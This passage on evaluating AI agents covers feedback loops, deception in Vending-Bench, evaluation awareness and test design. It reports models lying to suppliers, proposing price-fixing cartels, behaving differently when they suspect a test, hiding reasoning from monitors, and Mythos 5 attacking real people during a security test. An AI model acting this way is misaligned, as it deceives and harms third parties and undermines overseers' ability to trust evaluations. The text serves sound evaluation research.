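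A later model, Claude Fable 5, again tried to deceive suppliers and control competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model told a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that did not exist. In a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was also the only model to propose fixing prices. Anthropic had said in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was working on training that would improve business skills without harming honesty, but no public evidence shows whether that training caused the change in Fable 5.

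An agent can compete without lying. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding customers for faulty goods, although it took part in cartels.

Two other experiments by Anthropic suggest that a model can also be hard to fool without distrusting everyone. In the first, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't told to expect lies, but it could identify the liar by comparing reports. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

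In the second experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favored the wrong one. They could find the right answer only if each agent shared what it alone knew and the others took it seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 36 percent for other models. Being more suspicious of all messages should help in the first experiment but hurt in the second, so Mythos 5 must have judged individual messages better.

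Anderson also warns that agents trained to resist influence may hold on to their current goal more tightly, which would make them harder for people to correct. He expects the opposite problem in agents trained to work under a coordinating agent, because they may defer to a group when they should refuse. A second model that penalizes bad behavior would not solve either problem if the behavior still earned a high reward, because training could then teach the agent to hide it.

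### Why good results may not carry over

Developers often test agents against copies of themselves because copies are easy to obtain, but this can hide serious weaknesses. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points per round against a copy of itself, which is the best joint result the game allows, but earns nothing against a partner that always defects. Copies can also fail together in ways that mixed groups might not, as when Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment.

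Simulations also tend to leave out delays. In the war games, both sides choose an action each turn and see the result before the next turn. A real counterpart might respond after an hour, or only when its software next runs. An agent that has learned in simulation to pause for one turn and watch for a reaction may wrongly conclude that nothing is responding.

Stakes are harder to reproduce. A simulated deadline was enough to change GPT-5.2's behavior, and a real deployment may involve pressures that no one thought to include in the simulation. A model may also act differently because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

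Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

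A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96 percent figure does not show how much the test results were distorted. Anthropic investigated this question in the earlier Opus 4.8 by suppressing the internal patterns that represent awareness of being tested, and the model's behavior changed only modestly.

Even so, Opus 4.8 was good at recognizing tests. Anthropic showed it transcripts and asked how likely each was to come from an evaluation. It easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, even though Anthropic had put more effort into making the simulations realistic than most evaluators do. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real work in a working software environment. AISI found that the model could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79 percent accuracy.

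Suspecting that it is in a simulation can make a model behave better or worse. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that the simulation allowed price fixing and went ahead. At other times, it declined to join a cartel because it thought the rules might forbid it. Andon Labs contrasts this with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on ethical grounds. An agent that avoids conflict in a test only because it expects a penalty may not do so where it expects none.

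A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

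Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. An agent that escalates in a simulated loop has shown that it can make that mistake. Good behavior is less informative, because the agent may have recognized the test.

A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what it noticed. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6. A model might therefore recognize a loop, or decide to exploit its partner, without writing anything about it, so a test should rely mainly on what the agent does.

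### What a sound test would include

A good test would use partners that the agent had not encountered in training. They should include language models from other companies and simple programs, such as a repricer, an automatic responder or a client that keeps retrying, and they should vary in how quickly they respond. Such a test would show whether the agent handles loops well only with copies of itself or with partners that answer at once.

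Each loop also needs a harmless counterpart that looks similar. The robot experiment with ten-month-old infants suggests a way to build one. Testers can record a partner's messages in a real loop and replay them to another agent. The opening looks the same, but the recording does not react to the second agent. An agent that quits both exchanges equally early has learned to avoid repetition rather than to recognize a loop.

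| Episode | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A program reacts to the agent, and the exchange is growing | Lower the loop gain or stop |
| A recording of that program plays | Find out that it does not react, and continue useful work |
| An outside event changes both sides' behavior | Look for the common cause |
| A job or negotiation needs many rounds | Continue until it is finished |
| The partner makes one harmful mistake | Protect the work without starting a series of reprisals |
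| The partner demands more after every concession | Stop conceding, and ask the owner if necessary |

The last episode tests for exploitation, and the prisoner's dilemma suggests how to score it. The exploiter should not earn more from the agent than an honest partner would. Without this check, training could raise the score simply by making the agent give in. Some episodes should also include a deadline that becomes pressing only near the end, because a short test would have missed GPT-5.2's change of behavior.

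The simulation needs to give the agent ways to end the loop, such as not replying or canceling its own scheduled jobs. The test should check that the loop has ended and that no job like Flux's is still running, because an agent's statement that it has stopped may be wrong.

The results should include three measurements. *Detection delay* is the number of rounds between the start of a loop and the agent's first effective response. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that the agent interrupts. The *loss to the user* includes wasted money, unfinished work and whatever the agent gave away to end the conflict. If a settlement could harm other people, as a cartel harms buyers, the results should list that harm separately.

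Reporting the measurements separately matters because the best agent depends on where its owner will use it. Suppose a loop wastes $1 a round and interrupting a harmless exchange costs $20. If p is the share of exchanges that are loops, D the detection delay and f the false alarm rate, the average cost in dollars is

p × D + (1 − p) × f × 20

The table compares an agent that stops quickly with one that waits for more evidence.

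| | Quick agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 5 rounds | 25 rounds |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Average cost if half of exchanges are loops | $4.50 | $12.70 |
| Average cost if 1 in 200 is a loop | about $4.00 | about $0.52 |

The quick agent would do better than the patient one on a test with equal numbers of loops and harmless exchanges. In ordinary use, where loops are probably much rarer, it would cost its owner nearly eight times as much. But the formula assumes a steady loop, and waiting could cost far more in a growing loop like the booksellers'.

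A tester needs about 300 episodes without a serious escalation to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent causes one in less than 1 percent of episodes. That is thirty times as many runs as Elbaum and Panter did for each version, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

Testers can also estimate how much an agent's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. They could build some episodes from records of real work and give others obvious signs of being artificial, while keeping the conflict the same. If the agent is more patient or more honest in the artificial episodes, the test probably overstates how well it will behave in real use. Equal results would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the agent might have recognized both versions as tests.

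A trial in real use can avoid this problem, at least for detection. As in the routers' test mode, software could record when an agent's loop detector would have stopped an exchange, but let the exchange continue under a fixed spending limit. People could then check a sample of the alarms and a sample of long exchanges that raised none, before letting the detector stop exchanges.
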